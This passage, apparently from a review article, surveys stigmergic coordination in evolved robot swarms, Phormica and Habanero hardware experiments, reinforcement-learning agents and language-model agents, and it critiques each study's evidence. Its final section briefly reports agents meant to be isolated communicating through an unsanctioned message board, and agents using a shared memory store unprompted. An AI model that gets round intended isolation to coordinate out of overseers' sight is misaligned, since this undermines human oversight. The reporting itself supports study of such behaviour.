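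The controllers in this test were also sequences of coded instructions, not neural networks, and they had no foraging task in which a mark could save time. The result of 0.068 in both conditions is therefore weak evidence about whether evolved networks benefit from markers they can sense.

A later version of Genesis replaced the instructions with small networks and added NEAT-style species. In preliminary tests with four random seeds, genome size and the number of species differed between the real and sham conditions. The paper lists the same sensors for this version, so it is unclear how S could have caused the difference. With only four seeds, the difference could be due to chance.

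### Controls for a convincing experiment

No single comparison can show both that evolved agents communicate through markers and that they benefit from it. The table lists the questions an experiment has to answer separately.

| Question | Comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agents detect the marker? | Place marker by hand and see whether they respond | A response does not show that the marker is useful |
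| Does the evolved network depend on it? | Lesion test that stops deposits but leaves sensors working | Other lesions may disrupt movement |
| Does the position of the marks matter? | Same amount of marker in scrambled places | Scrambled marks may actively mislead |
| How much does marking help overall? | Populations re-evolved without markers | One run may be unusually good or bad |
| Is the effect due to the mark or its cost? | Sham control, also evolved from the start | It shows nothing if agents cannot sense the real mark |
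| Do agents use one another's marks? | Populations in which each agent senses only its own | Agents may still follow one another by sight |

Experimenters also have to avoid picking a lucky network. If they choose the best of 32 networks after one trial each, its score is probably due in part to an easy layout. To avoid this, Montes-Gonzalez took the best networks from the last ten generations, chose among them on 12 new trials, and tested the chosen network on 100 more. He used the same 100 trials for the normal, silent and scrambled signals, so differences between layouts could not affect the comparison.

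Private marks, which only the ant that made them can sense, would show how much of the benefit of marking comes from communication. Suppose colonies with shared marks collect 130 units of food on average, colonies with private marks collect 115, and colonies without marks collect 95. Marking would then add 35 units, of which 20 could come from ants sensing their own marks and 15 would depend on marks from others.

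If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30 units, an experimenter would need about 63 evolutionary runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that last difference, of 15 units, at the usual 5% significance level. Yegenoglu and colleagues report that one generation of their smaller ant network took just under two minutes on a high-performance computer. At that speed, a run of 1,700 generations would take about 57 hours, and 63 runs in each of the three conditions, one after another, would take nearly 15 months.

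## Evolved marker use on physical robots in the 2020s

A simulated marker is a number that a program lowers at every step. A physical robot has to put something on the floor that other robots can sense, and that lasts long enough to be useful and then disappears by itself. The substance and the equipment also have to be safe, cheap and light enough for a small robot to carry.

### Where to keep the mark

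Payton and colleagues introduced an early solution, the "virtual pheromone", in 2001. Robots pass short-range infrared messages to their neighbours, which store them or act on them, so no mark is stored in the environment. Salman, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Phormica* that this needs a line of sight between robots. A robot that arrives after the others have left receives no messages, so the method is closer to direct signalling than to stigmergy.

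Other researchers use equipment in the room to maintain the marks, as Hunt and colleagues did when they projected light behind their Kilobots. A computer can then make the marks spread and fade at any chosen rate, but a camera has to track every robot. Researchers have also tried marks that robots lay without this equipment.

| Type of mark | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Messages stored in other robots | Robots have to be within sight of one another |
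| Radio (RFID) tags in the floor | A robot reads one tag at a time, so it cannot easily sense a gradient |
| Projected light or a floor made of screens | A camera and a computer have to track the robots |
| Alcohol | Flammable, and the sensors are expensive |
| Heat or hot wax | Heating drains the battery |
| Paint that glows after exposure to ultraviolet light | Needs a dark room |
| Phormica's colour-changing floor | Needs a specially coated floor, indoors |

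*GenGrid* (2025) adds that alcohol is unsafe in unsupervised experiments and that the size of RFID tags limits how finely they can record a trail. It proposes instead a floor grid that uses light as the pheromone and exchanges information with the robots.

Phormica uses a floor coated with a photochromic pigment, which turns from white to magenta under ultraviolet light. The e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot, carries nine downward-facing ultraviolet lights that draw a trail 3 to 7.5 cm wide. The colour fades in about 50 seconds after the light is gone. A camera on the robot detects magenta in any direction, so the robot can see a mark before reaching it. The coated floor cost about €25 per square metre and the lights about €36 per robot.

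An e-puck travels 6 m in 50 seconds at its top speed of 12 cm per second, so a trail can outlast a trip across a small arena. Brighter ultraviolet light produces a stronger, longer-lasting colour, but Salman and colleagues had no mathematical model of how the colour fades. Sunlight also contains enough ultraviolet to colour the floor.

The tests used five robots with hand-written rules. In one task the robots avoided floor that was already coloured, in another they laid trails from food to the nest, and in the third they marked workstations where a job was done. In 20 runs of each task with marks and 20 without, the robots did significantly better with marks. This is good evidence that the hardware works, but a foraging robot could follow its own trail back to the food, so some of the gain in that task may have come from external memory rather than communication between robots.

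### Four ways to design a swarm

In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) used Phormica to test neuroevolution on real robots. They compared four sources of controllers for a swarm of eight e-pucks.

EvoPheromone, the neuroevolution method, used a network with no hidden neurons. Its 61 inputs connected directly to seven outputs, and evolution set all 427 weights.

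Habanero, the researchers' own method, built controllers from ready-made program modules. These were seven behaviours, including wandering, stopping, approaching pheromone and avoiding it, and six conditions for switching between them, such as seeing pheromone or a coloured light. Each behaviour could leave a thick trail, a thin one or none. A search program chose up to four behaviours, linked them through the conditions and tuned the settings, with 105 parameters in all. Habanero and EvoPheromone each had 100,000 simulated trials to produce one controller.

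Ten people, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, had four hours per task to design controllers from Habanero's pieces. The fourth controller was a random walk, in which a robot drove straight until it met an obstacle and then turned a random amount.

The researchers tested ten controllers for each method on each of four tasks, 160 in total. They ran each controller once in simulation and once on the robots, for three minutes each time. The robots could sense only whether pheromone was present, not how strong it was.

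### From the simulator to the floor

The table compares EvoPheromone with Habanero and the human designers.

| Task | EvoPheromone in simulation | EvoPheromone on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Gather anywhere | As good as both | Worse than Habanero |
| Choose the better of two regions | Worse than both | Worse than both, about the same as a random walk |
| Pass through a gate and gather | As good as both | Worse than both, and worse than a random walk |
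| Stop when a light comes on | Worse than both | Worse than both |

In the gathering task, robots could not sense one another directly, so they had to rely on pheromone. EvoPheromone's robots drove in circles while marking, then followed the trails to places with a lot of pheromone. This worked in simulation, but the real robots did not avoid the walls properly. The human designers' robots marked continuously and, in the physical tests, ended up in separate clusters. Habanero's robots did significantly better.

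In the second task, each robot earned two points per time step in a region marked by blue lights and one point in a region marked by green lights. The lights went out after 70 to 90 seconds. EvoPheromone's robots stayed in whichever region they entered first, even in simulation. The human designers' robots found the blue region but could not stay there after the lights went out. Habanero's swarm chose the blue region in every run and used pheromone to remain there, although some real robots moved past its edge and lost points.

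The robots had to remember the region for another 90 to 110 seconds, about twice as long as one mark lasted. The marks could preserve the choice only if robots kept renewing them, in which case they served as the swarm's shared memory.

In the third task, the robots started behind a wall with a narrow gate and had to pass through it to gather in a green region, whose lights also went out halfway through the run. EvoPheromone's networks steered the robots along the walls until they reached the gate. This worked in simulation, but the real robots got stuck against the walls. Habanero's robots wandered through the gate by chance and then marked the green region. The marks attracted other robots and kept them there.

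In the last task, robots had to keep moving until a blue light came on at a random moment between 70 and 90 seconds, then stand still. Not every robot could see the light. When Habanero's robots saw it, they stopped or turned on the spot and laid pheromone, and others stopped when they saw the pheromone. The human designers found much the same solution and did equally well.

EvoPheromone produced a shortcut in which the robots used pheromone to repel one another, gradually spreading out until they came to rest against the walls. Evolution had tuned this process to finish at about the time the light usually appeared. The scoring penalized such a shortcut only lightly, since a swarm that ignored the light and always stopped at 80 seconds would be wrong by only 5 seconds on average, less than 3% of the run. The network had no internal memory for counting time, so the robots must have relied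 on the spreading itself to time their stop.

Across the four tasks, Habanero ranked first on the real robots and the human designers second. The comparison had no lesion test or re-evolved control without pheromone, so it does not measure how much the marks contributed. The best evidence that Habanero's robots needed the marks comes from the gathering task, where the robots had no other way to find one another.

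### Marking in short bursts

Habanero's success at gathering depended on robots marking only briefly. A robot that marks continuously is always close to its own fresh trail. If it also approaches pheromone, it may circle there indefinitely while other robots do the same elsewhere. The human designers expected continuous marking to draw all the robots to one place, but on the real floor it trapped them in several places.

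Each stretch of trail lasts 50 seconds, so a robot that moves at top speed and leaves the widest trail can keep up to 0.45 square metres of floor coloured. Eight such robots could colour 3.6 square metres if their trails did not overlap. If they marked for a tenth of the time, they would colour at most 0.36 square metres, in isolated patches. A robot would then be more likely to move away from its own mark and encounter another robot's.

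This is the same saturation problem that Hunt and colleagues found with their Kilobots, but Habanero could solve it because each behaviour had its own setting for depositing. For example, it could make robots mark while stopped but not while searching. EvoPheromone's network also controlled its deposits, so it could in principle have evolved a similar solution.

### Overfitting a simulator

Salman and colleagues attribute EvoPheromone's losses on the real robots to the reality gap. They compare it to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. Similarly, a flexible network can come to depend on simulator details that are absent from the real world.

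Suppose a network that slides along walls gets seven of eight robots through a gate in simulation but only one in reality. Another network wanders, and gets five through in simulation and four in reality. Evolution in simulation will select the first network. A method that can only combine a few ready-made behaviours may be unable to produce wall-sliding, so it has fewer chances to exploit differences between simulation and reality.

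Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, had tested this explanation more broadly, without pheromone. They used 20 e-pucks, five tasks and several versions of four evolutionary methods, including NEAT. In simulation, the networks performed about as well as controllers from Chocolate, an assembly method related to Habanero. On real robots, the performance of all the networks dropped sharply, to only slightly better than a random walk, while Chocolate's dropped much less. The differences between the evolutionary methods also disappeared.

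The random walk performed about the same in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. Its errors most hurt controllers that an optimiser had chosen for their simulated scores. One likely error was in friction, as simulated robots slipped past walls and one another while real ones stuck. Real robots also differ slightly in their motors and sensors, which broke up the orderly circles that identical simulated robots drove in.

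A network's flexibility depends on more than the number of parameters that evolution can change. The smallest networks in this study had 25 inputs and two outputs, giving only 50 weights, yet they still transferred badly. Habanero has more than twice as many parameters, but they select and adjust behaviours that people wrote beforehand.

Habanero's ready-made behaviours may account for some of its advantage. The similar behaviours that Salman and colleagues wrote for Phormica in 2020 all included obstacle avoidance. If Habanero's did too, its robots started with a solution to the problem that EvoPheromone failed to solve at the walls. A fairer test of flexibility would give EvoPheromone's network the same obstacle avoidance and evolve the rest of its behaviour.

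### Evolved networks that transferred

Evolved neural networks can control real robot swarms. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, evolved networks in simulation for homing, dispersing, clustering and monitoring an area. They then ran the networks outdoors on up to ten floating robots, which performed about as well as the simulated ones. However, these robots did not use markers, and open water has fewer walls to get stuck against, so the result does not show that EvoPheromone's strategies could have transferred.

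Salman and colleagues also tested a deliberately simple form of neuroevolution and did not adapt it to each task. They chose it because Hasselmann and colleagues had found that more advanced methods did no better when they too were not adapted to each task. This is a reasonable way to compare automatic methods, but an experimenter who wanted a good controller for one task could adjust the sensors, the scoring and the simulator. EvoPheromone was already behind in simulation in two of the four tasks, so the reality gap cannot fully explain its poor results.

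Several methods might help evolved controllers transfer to real robots. Hecker and Moses's foraging robots did better with parameters evolved under realistic sensor errors, but Hasselmann and colleagues had already included noise in their simulations, so noise alone was not enough for their networks. They consider regularisation the most promising approach. It restricts how closely a network can fit its training conditions, for example by stopping evolution before the networks become too specialised. Another possibility is to test some controllers on real robots during evolution and use the results to predict which others will transfer.

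### A signal in a world with friction

Communication can also fail to transfer between simulators. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) took two neural networks that had evolved together in a flat simulation and moved them to a three-dimensional one with friction, inertia and collisions. He adjusted how their inputs and outputs connected to the simulated robots, but did not evolve the networks further. The robots had to find food among obstacles and could use direct signalling.

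In 30 trials, one robot reached the food once and the other never did. Montes-Gonzalez then gave the second robot the direction of its partner whenever the partner signalled. Its path changed and it did better in some trials, but it still never reached the food because it could not get around the obstacles.

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, continued the evolution in the three-dimensional world for another 150 generations. The robots now reached the food much more often. A robot signalled after it had found food, and its partner received a value that combined the sender's direction and distance:

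signal = (θ / π) × e^(−d / 0.563)

where θ is the angle to the sender and d is the distance in metres. The signal could therefore have guided the partner to the food. In 500 trials, however, switching it off made no clear difference.

| Robot | Reached food with signal | Reached food without signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| B | 71.2% | 73.4% |

The signal seemed to help robots that were stuck. In the longest trials, a stuck robot got free at 12.2% of decision points when it was receiving a signal and at 1.5% when it was not. Montes-Gonzalez found the same function in the flat simulation. The signal therefore appears to have kept its function after the move, though it had less effect in a world where robots got stuck much more often.

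The evidence that the signal freed the robots is weaker than those percentages suggest. A robot received a signal only when its partner was already at the food, so decision points with and without a signal could also have differed in the robots' locations and in crowding. The 2,054 decision points with a signal came from 150 trials, and many may have come from the same few episodes in which a robot was stuck. A clearer test would switch the signal off only while a robot was stuck.

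The designer had also built much of the signalling into the task. A fixed rule made each robot signal 90% of the time it was at the food, and the fitness score rewarded it for doing so. Each robot also had an input for the direction of the food. Montes-Gonzalez later suggested that this input may explain why communication needed so much support, since robots that could sense the food's direction in his value-of-information experiment stopped signalling altogether.

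### Builders and diggers

L. Mahadevan's group at Harvard built robots whose marks depended on a projector and a camera. The researchers wrote the robots' rules by hand and wanted to find out how small changes to those rules would affect what a group of robots built (Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan, 2026, *Robotectonics*).

The robots moved on a translucent screen measuring 67 by 56 cm. A camera tracked them, and a projector lit the screen wherever they went. This light, called "photormone", decayed at 2% per second, so a mark lost half its brightness in about 35 seconds. Each robot had two light sensors underneath, 1 cm apart, and a magnet for carrying small plastic cylinders.

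A parameter C, between 0 and 1, set how much a robot's steering depended on the light:

turning = C × (response to the difference between left and right) + (1 − C) × (random turning)

At C = 0 a robot wandered at random, and at C = 1 it steered only by the light. A second parameter, K, determined what the robot did with the cylinders. With K positive, robots picked up cylinders where the light was weak and dropped them where it was strong, which helped build piles where robots had recently been. With K negative, they did the reverse, removing cylinders from those places.

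The researchers tested five values of C, with five runs of up to ten minutes for each. The robots left scattered clusters when C was low and built one large pile when it was high. Robots that steered by light but had no threshold for dropping cylinders left them almost at random, while robots that had a threshold but did not steer by light formed piles slowly.

These robots could also trap themselves with their own marks. A robot that turns strongly towards brighter light can end up driving in a small circle, where each lap renews the light that keeps it circling. Habanero had reduced this risk by making robots mark less often. Giardina and colleagues made each robot turn less sharply so that it could not trap itself, but five or more together could still form a trap, which then became the starting point for a pile.

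For digging, the researchers set C to 1 and K to −1 and arranged the cylinders in seven layers along one wall. They also projected a small patch of light at the wall to start the robots off, because robots must gather where there is something to dig in order to make a tunnel. The patch then faded like any other mark, and the robots dug cooperatively through the layers.

Evolution could tune C and K, but tuning K would require a score that distinguished good structures from bad ones. A mutation that changed K from slightly positive to slightly negative would make a swarm take apart the kind of pile its ancestors built.

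## Reward-trained and language-model agents in the 2020s

In the evolutionary experiments, a network's weights stayed fixed during its life and changed only in its descendants. Reinforcement learning changes the weights while the agent practises the task. After each step, the program gives the agent a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

Learning to leave marks is harder with reinforcement learning than with evolution. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues scored a whole colony over up to 2,000 steps, so their evolutionary algorithm did not need to identify which act had brought in the food. If networks that marked trails collected more, the algorithm copied those networks whole. A reinforcement learner has to connect its rewards to particular actions, which is difficult for marking because the benefit comes late and often goes to another agent.

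### Getting credit to a deposit

In Q-learning, a common method, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what actually happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Repeated updates carry the effect of a reward back, one step at a time, to the estimates for the actions that led to it.

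A delay between action and reward does not necessarily prevent learning on its own. Aina and Ha set the discount factor γ to 0.99 for their simulated digging robots, so a reward of 50 that arrives 60 steps after an action still adds about 27 to that action's value, compared with less than 0.1 if γ were 0.9.

But if a teammate collects the reward, the agent that left the mark gets nothing and learns that marking is worthless. One remedy is to reward the whole team whenever any member succeeds. Aina and Ha tried this by dividing the 50 points for each pellet equally, which would give each robot in a team of eight 6.25 points. Each robot then also gets points for pellets that had nothing to do with its marks, so it needs a lot of experience to tell useful marks from useless ones.

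Q-learning can also fail to credit a mark for a later reward. An agent that has walked away from its mark may see exactly the same surroundings as if it had left none. Its value estimates for the two cases are then identical, so Q-learning cannot pass the reward back to the act of leaving the mark.

Designers usually avoid these problems by making the deposits automatic, as Aina and Ha did.

*Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 forerunner of these systems, also used the marker field to reward its agents. They moved around a 28-by-28 grid to form the shape of a handwritten digit. A fixed rule added marker where an agent stood inside the target shape and weakened marks outside it. Each agent chose a nearby marked cell, favouring strong and close marks, and earned a reward for moving towards it. This broke the team's goal into small tasks that each agent could learn separately.

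In *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, 119 agents had to form a "4", and 83% ended up inside the shape, compared with 47% in a version trained without markers. Also making agents give way to neighbours with higher priority raised the 83% to 97.5%. The version without markers also lacked the reward for getting closer to a marker, so its agents earned nothing until they entered the shape. The 36-point gap may therefore come more from the frequent rewards than from information in the markers.

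### When every agent is changing

Agents that learn at the same time face another difficulty, because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do, which keeps changing. Suppose a robot earns 100 points by entering an empty tunnel and nothing by entering an occupied one. If other robots occupy the tunnel 20% of the time, entering earns an average of 80 points. Once they learn to dig more and occupy it 70% of the time, entering earns an average of 30, and the first robot's estimate is out of date.

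A marker field can make the estimate more stable. If robots in the tunnel leave fresh marks that the first robot can sense, it can learn one value for a marked tunnel and another for an unmarked one. Those values stay at 0 and 100 no matter how often the others enter. The field doesn't fully solve the problem, because the others may also change how they behave inside.

Aina and Ha tested this with robots that fetched pellets through a narrow tunnel. Each robot had its own network and could move in four directions or stop. Their shared marker map recorded whether a robot had recently been in a cell, whether it was carrying a pellet and what it was doing, which is much more than an ant could learn from the strength of a trail.

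In one comparison, Aina and Ha added features one at a time. Robots that learned independently did well alone or in pairs, but larger teams jammed the tunnel, even with a shared reward. With the marker map, teams of three and four learned to space themselves out and give way. Teams of five still got stuck until the researchers trained the robots in stages, adding one learner at a time while the earlier robots' networks stayed fixed.

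A second comparison tested the full system against six other methods. The table shows how many pellets the full system and three of those methods delivered per episode. MAPPO and MADDPG use information about the whole team during training, but each robot later acts on its own observations.

| Robots | Markers and staged training | Independent Q-learning | MAPPO | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 43 | 43 | 33 |
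| 2 | 87 | 63 | 99 | 33 |
| 3 | 102 | 99 | 92 | 17 |
| 4 | 115 | 73 | 57 | 28 |
| 5 | 114 | 79 | 21 | 3 |
| 6 | 105 | 43 | 22 | 3 |
| 7 | 109 | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 110 | 35 | 2 | 1 |

The other three methods delivered at most three pellets with eight robots. The full system's total hardly changed between four robots and eight, so its advantage in large teams was that extra robots did no harm. Some robots learned to stay idle, and in one team of five, two rested while the others worked. The map also included the density of robots in the tunnel, which helped each robot decide whether to enter or wait. A simple traffic counter at the entrance might have provided some of the same help.

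The table does not show how much the markers contributed, because no rival used staged training without markers. Staged training alone reduces the problem of changing teammates, since only one robot learns at a time. The first comparison is better evidence, because it added markers separately for teams of three and four. However, its results are hard to reconcile with the table. Independent learners failed with three robots in the first comparison but delivered 99 pellets in the second, almost as many as the full system. Aina and Ha used both a deterministic and a random version of the environment, which may account for the difference.

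### Marking ground already searched

In *PILOC*, Liu, Feng and Zhang (2025) compared markers with direct messages in a search task. Two agents had 250 steps to find six moving targets on an unfamiliar 60-by-60 map. Each agent automatically added 1 unit of marker to its cell at every step, up to a limit of 10, and 2% of all marker evaporated per step. The designers also built in the response to markers by rewarding agents for moving to places with less marker, so that they would avoid ground either had just searched.

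The messages worked only at short range, where two agents merged their maps of obstacles and of the areas they had already seen. Liu and colleagues trained versions with and without each channel and tested them on 250 maps.

| Channels available | Found all six targets | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.6% | 170 |
| Messages only | 88.8% | 147 |
| Markers only | 91.2% | 139 |
| Both | 95.6% | 129 |

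Agents with only markers did slightly better than agents with only messages, the reverse of what Karpul usually found with evolved agents. But the difference was only six maps out of 250, or 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. Agents with both channels led agents with neither by 35 maps, much more than chance differences between maps would normally produce. That lead may still depend partly on luck in training, because Liu and colleagues report only one result for each version.

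Messages and marks probably helped in different situations. When the agents met, messages updated their maps, while marks could show an agent where its partner had searched when the partner was far away. Each agent also sensed its own marks, but these added less information because its map already recorded where it had been and how long ago. The marks could also have helped because the agents were rewarded for avoiding them and so learned to spread out.

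If a PILOC agent visited the same position more than three times in ten steps during testing, a hand-written program took over and led it to the nearest unexplored cell. The scores therefore reflect both the trained network and this program.

The success rate reached 100% with four or five agents. Repellent marks had stopped helping Hunt and colleagues' Kilobots when the robots marked nearly the whole floor. Five agents on a map of 3,600 cells are far from that point, because their marks would level off at a total of about 250 units, or 0.07 units per cell.

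### A marker field as a learner

In these systems, learning takes place in the agents' networks. Agents that never change can also learn collectively if the marker field stores the results of their choices, as Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, showed mathematically. They modelled the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* choosing among patches of bacteria. The probability that a worm chooses patch i is

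P(i) = τᵢAᵢ / Σ τⱼAⱼ

where τᵢ is the pheromone at the patch, Aᵢ is the attractiveness of its food, and the sum covers all the patches. After each choice, a fraction ρ of all pheromone remains, and the chosen patch, k, gains an amount Q. The probabilities then change as follows:

chosen patch: P → P + s(1 − P)

every other patch: P → P − sP

with s = QAₖ / (ρ Σ τⱼAⱼ + QAₖ)

This has the same form as cross-learning, a rule that makes a single learner more likely to repeat a rewarded action. In cross-learning, s is the reward multiplied by a learning rate.

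Suppose two patches have equally good food and hold 6 and 4 units of pheromone, so a worm chooses the first with probability 60%. If it does, and ρ is 0.9 and Q is 1, the patches then hold 6.4 and 3.6 units, and the probability rises to 64%. The formula gives the same result with s = 0.1. When patches are equally attractive and deposits balance losses, s equals the evaporation rate, 1 − ρ, so faster evaporation speeds up both learning and forgetting.

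When the food differs, a visit to the better patch produces a larger s than a visit to the worse one. Over many visits, the worms shift towards the better patch, although none of them compares the two or remembers an earlier choice.

The proof assumes that worms choose one at a time, that they all deposit the same amount of pheromone and that the food's attractiveness never changes. It also assumes that a patch's attraction rises in proportion to its pheromone, without limit. Vellinger and colleagues note that the senses of real worms saturate and that a worm's attraction to pheromone can turn into aversion. The model also matches cross-learning only in form, because s, which corresponds to the learning rate, shrinks as pheromone builds up, while the usual rule keeps that rate constant.

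The model closely fitted recordings of 299 worms spreading over four patches. The fit is weak evidence that the worms used pheromone, because a formula that did not include pheromone had already fitted such data well.

Vellinger and colleagues then used the learning rule in a simulation where the only good food was at one site for the first 100 rounds and at another for the next 400. The swarm moved to the new site in 13 of 100 runs. In the rest, its earlier choices kept it at a site that no longer had any food, much as a strong trail kept Argentine ants on a long branch after a shorter one opened.

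When 10% of the swarm's members ignored pheromone and chose by food alone, the swarm moved in every run, even though these explorers still deposited pheromone. Limiting how many past choices the swarm could remember, which stood in for faster evaporation, also helped. Swarms with a short memory adapted quickly whether or not they had many explorers.

The proof doesn't cover this experiment because it assumes that the food stays the same. In cross-learning, a choice that earns nothing leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a settled swarm is unlikely to leave an empty site. In the worms' formula, by contrast, a patch with no attraction draws no worms, however much pheromone it holds. The simulation is good evidence that a few independent explorers can get a swarm that learns this way to leave an empty site, but the 13% figure may not apply to worms that can tell when food has gone.

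### Language models and a decaying schedule

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Agents built from them can coordinate by editing a shared document or leaving notes, which other agents can understand on first reading. These agents start with a common language, whereas Kawamura's ants had to evolve both the habit of depositing a signal and a useful response to it. Experiments with language-model agents therefore do not show how a code develops where none existed.

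Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, used small language models as agents to fill in a timetable for meeting rooms. A program divided the timetable into 20 two-hour blocks and gave each a "pressure" score, which rose with empty slots, double bookings and uneven use of the rooms. Agents saw one block at a time and proposed changes. The program tried each change on a copy and kept it only if the pressure fell.

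The main trace was the timetable itself, so this is mostly sematectonic stigmergy. The program also kept a fitness value for each block, which rose after a successful change and then decayed so that agents would eventually look at the block again. Rodriguez designed both the pressure score and the decay, so the agents learned neither.

He compared this method with one in which agents discussed the timetable in messages and with a "hierarchical" method that always worked on the worst block. All the methods used the same models.

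| Difficulty | Pressure field | Conversation | Worst block first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 of 90 solved | 30 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Medium | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Hard | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Overall, the pressure field solved 48.5% of the timetables and conversation solved 11.1%. But the pressure field used nearly four times as much text per attempt, so its advantage in text used per solved timetable was only 12%. The hierarchical method did badly mainly because, in two thirds of its runs, it kept returning to a block that the model could not improve and so never made a successful change.

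A single agent using the pressure field solved 25 of 30 easy timetables, two agents solved 28, and four solved 25. Agents' responses to each other's traces therefore cannot explain much of the method's success on easy timetables. A lone agent could build on its own earlier edits, and the program could test several changes at once.

The evidence for decay is also weak. The method solved 29 of 30 easy timetables with decay and 26 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). It solved 27 when Rodriguez switched off decay, the resting period after each change and the examples of earlier successes together. No controller had adapted to the decay, so removing it could not cause the kind of disruption that a lesion test can cause in an evolved network. But the easy timetables left little room for decay to help, and Rodriguez did not test its removal on the harder ones.

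### Sharing a world or working alone

In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler introduced SwarmWorld, in which language-model agents build technologies in a simulated world. They compared agents that searched in isolation with societies whose members shared a world. In the shared world, agents could find one another's artifacts, study them and run the control programs inside them. Envisioning reports in its online glossary that agents usually began to reuse a technology after observing an existing artifact rather than hearing about it from another agent.

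The shared societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the strongest artifact. The isolated baseline was best-of-N, a demanding comparison in which the experimenter makes many separate attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing an exceptional design, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one. However, the successful agent has only its own inventions, while a society can combine and maintain those of all its members.

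According to Downes (2026), who quotes the paper's conclusions, some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers although nobody had assigned these roles. The agents also formed separate neighbourhoods, linked by a few agents with contacts in several.

Reading other agents' work leaves an agent fewer resources for its own search. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) measured this by giving language-model agents a fixed budget of tokens, the small units of text that such models process. Agents used this budget both to act and to choose peers and study their skills. The agents built on their peers' skills, but populations that controlled their own social learning did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. A shared world may thus help agents accumulate technologies without making every kind of learning more efficient.

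### Notes that nobody asked for

In these experiments, the designers intended the agents to use a shared space. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

A controlled study later that year, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), examined separately whether agents left notes and whether they read them. The agents could write to a common store, but nobody told them that others could use it or asked them to collaborate. When an entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 test worlds, or 98%. Whether they left entries varied much more, with some models saving an intermediate result in every world and others in none.
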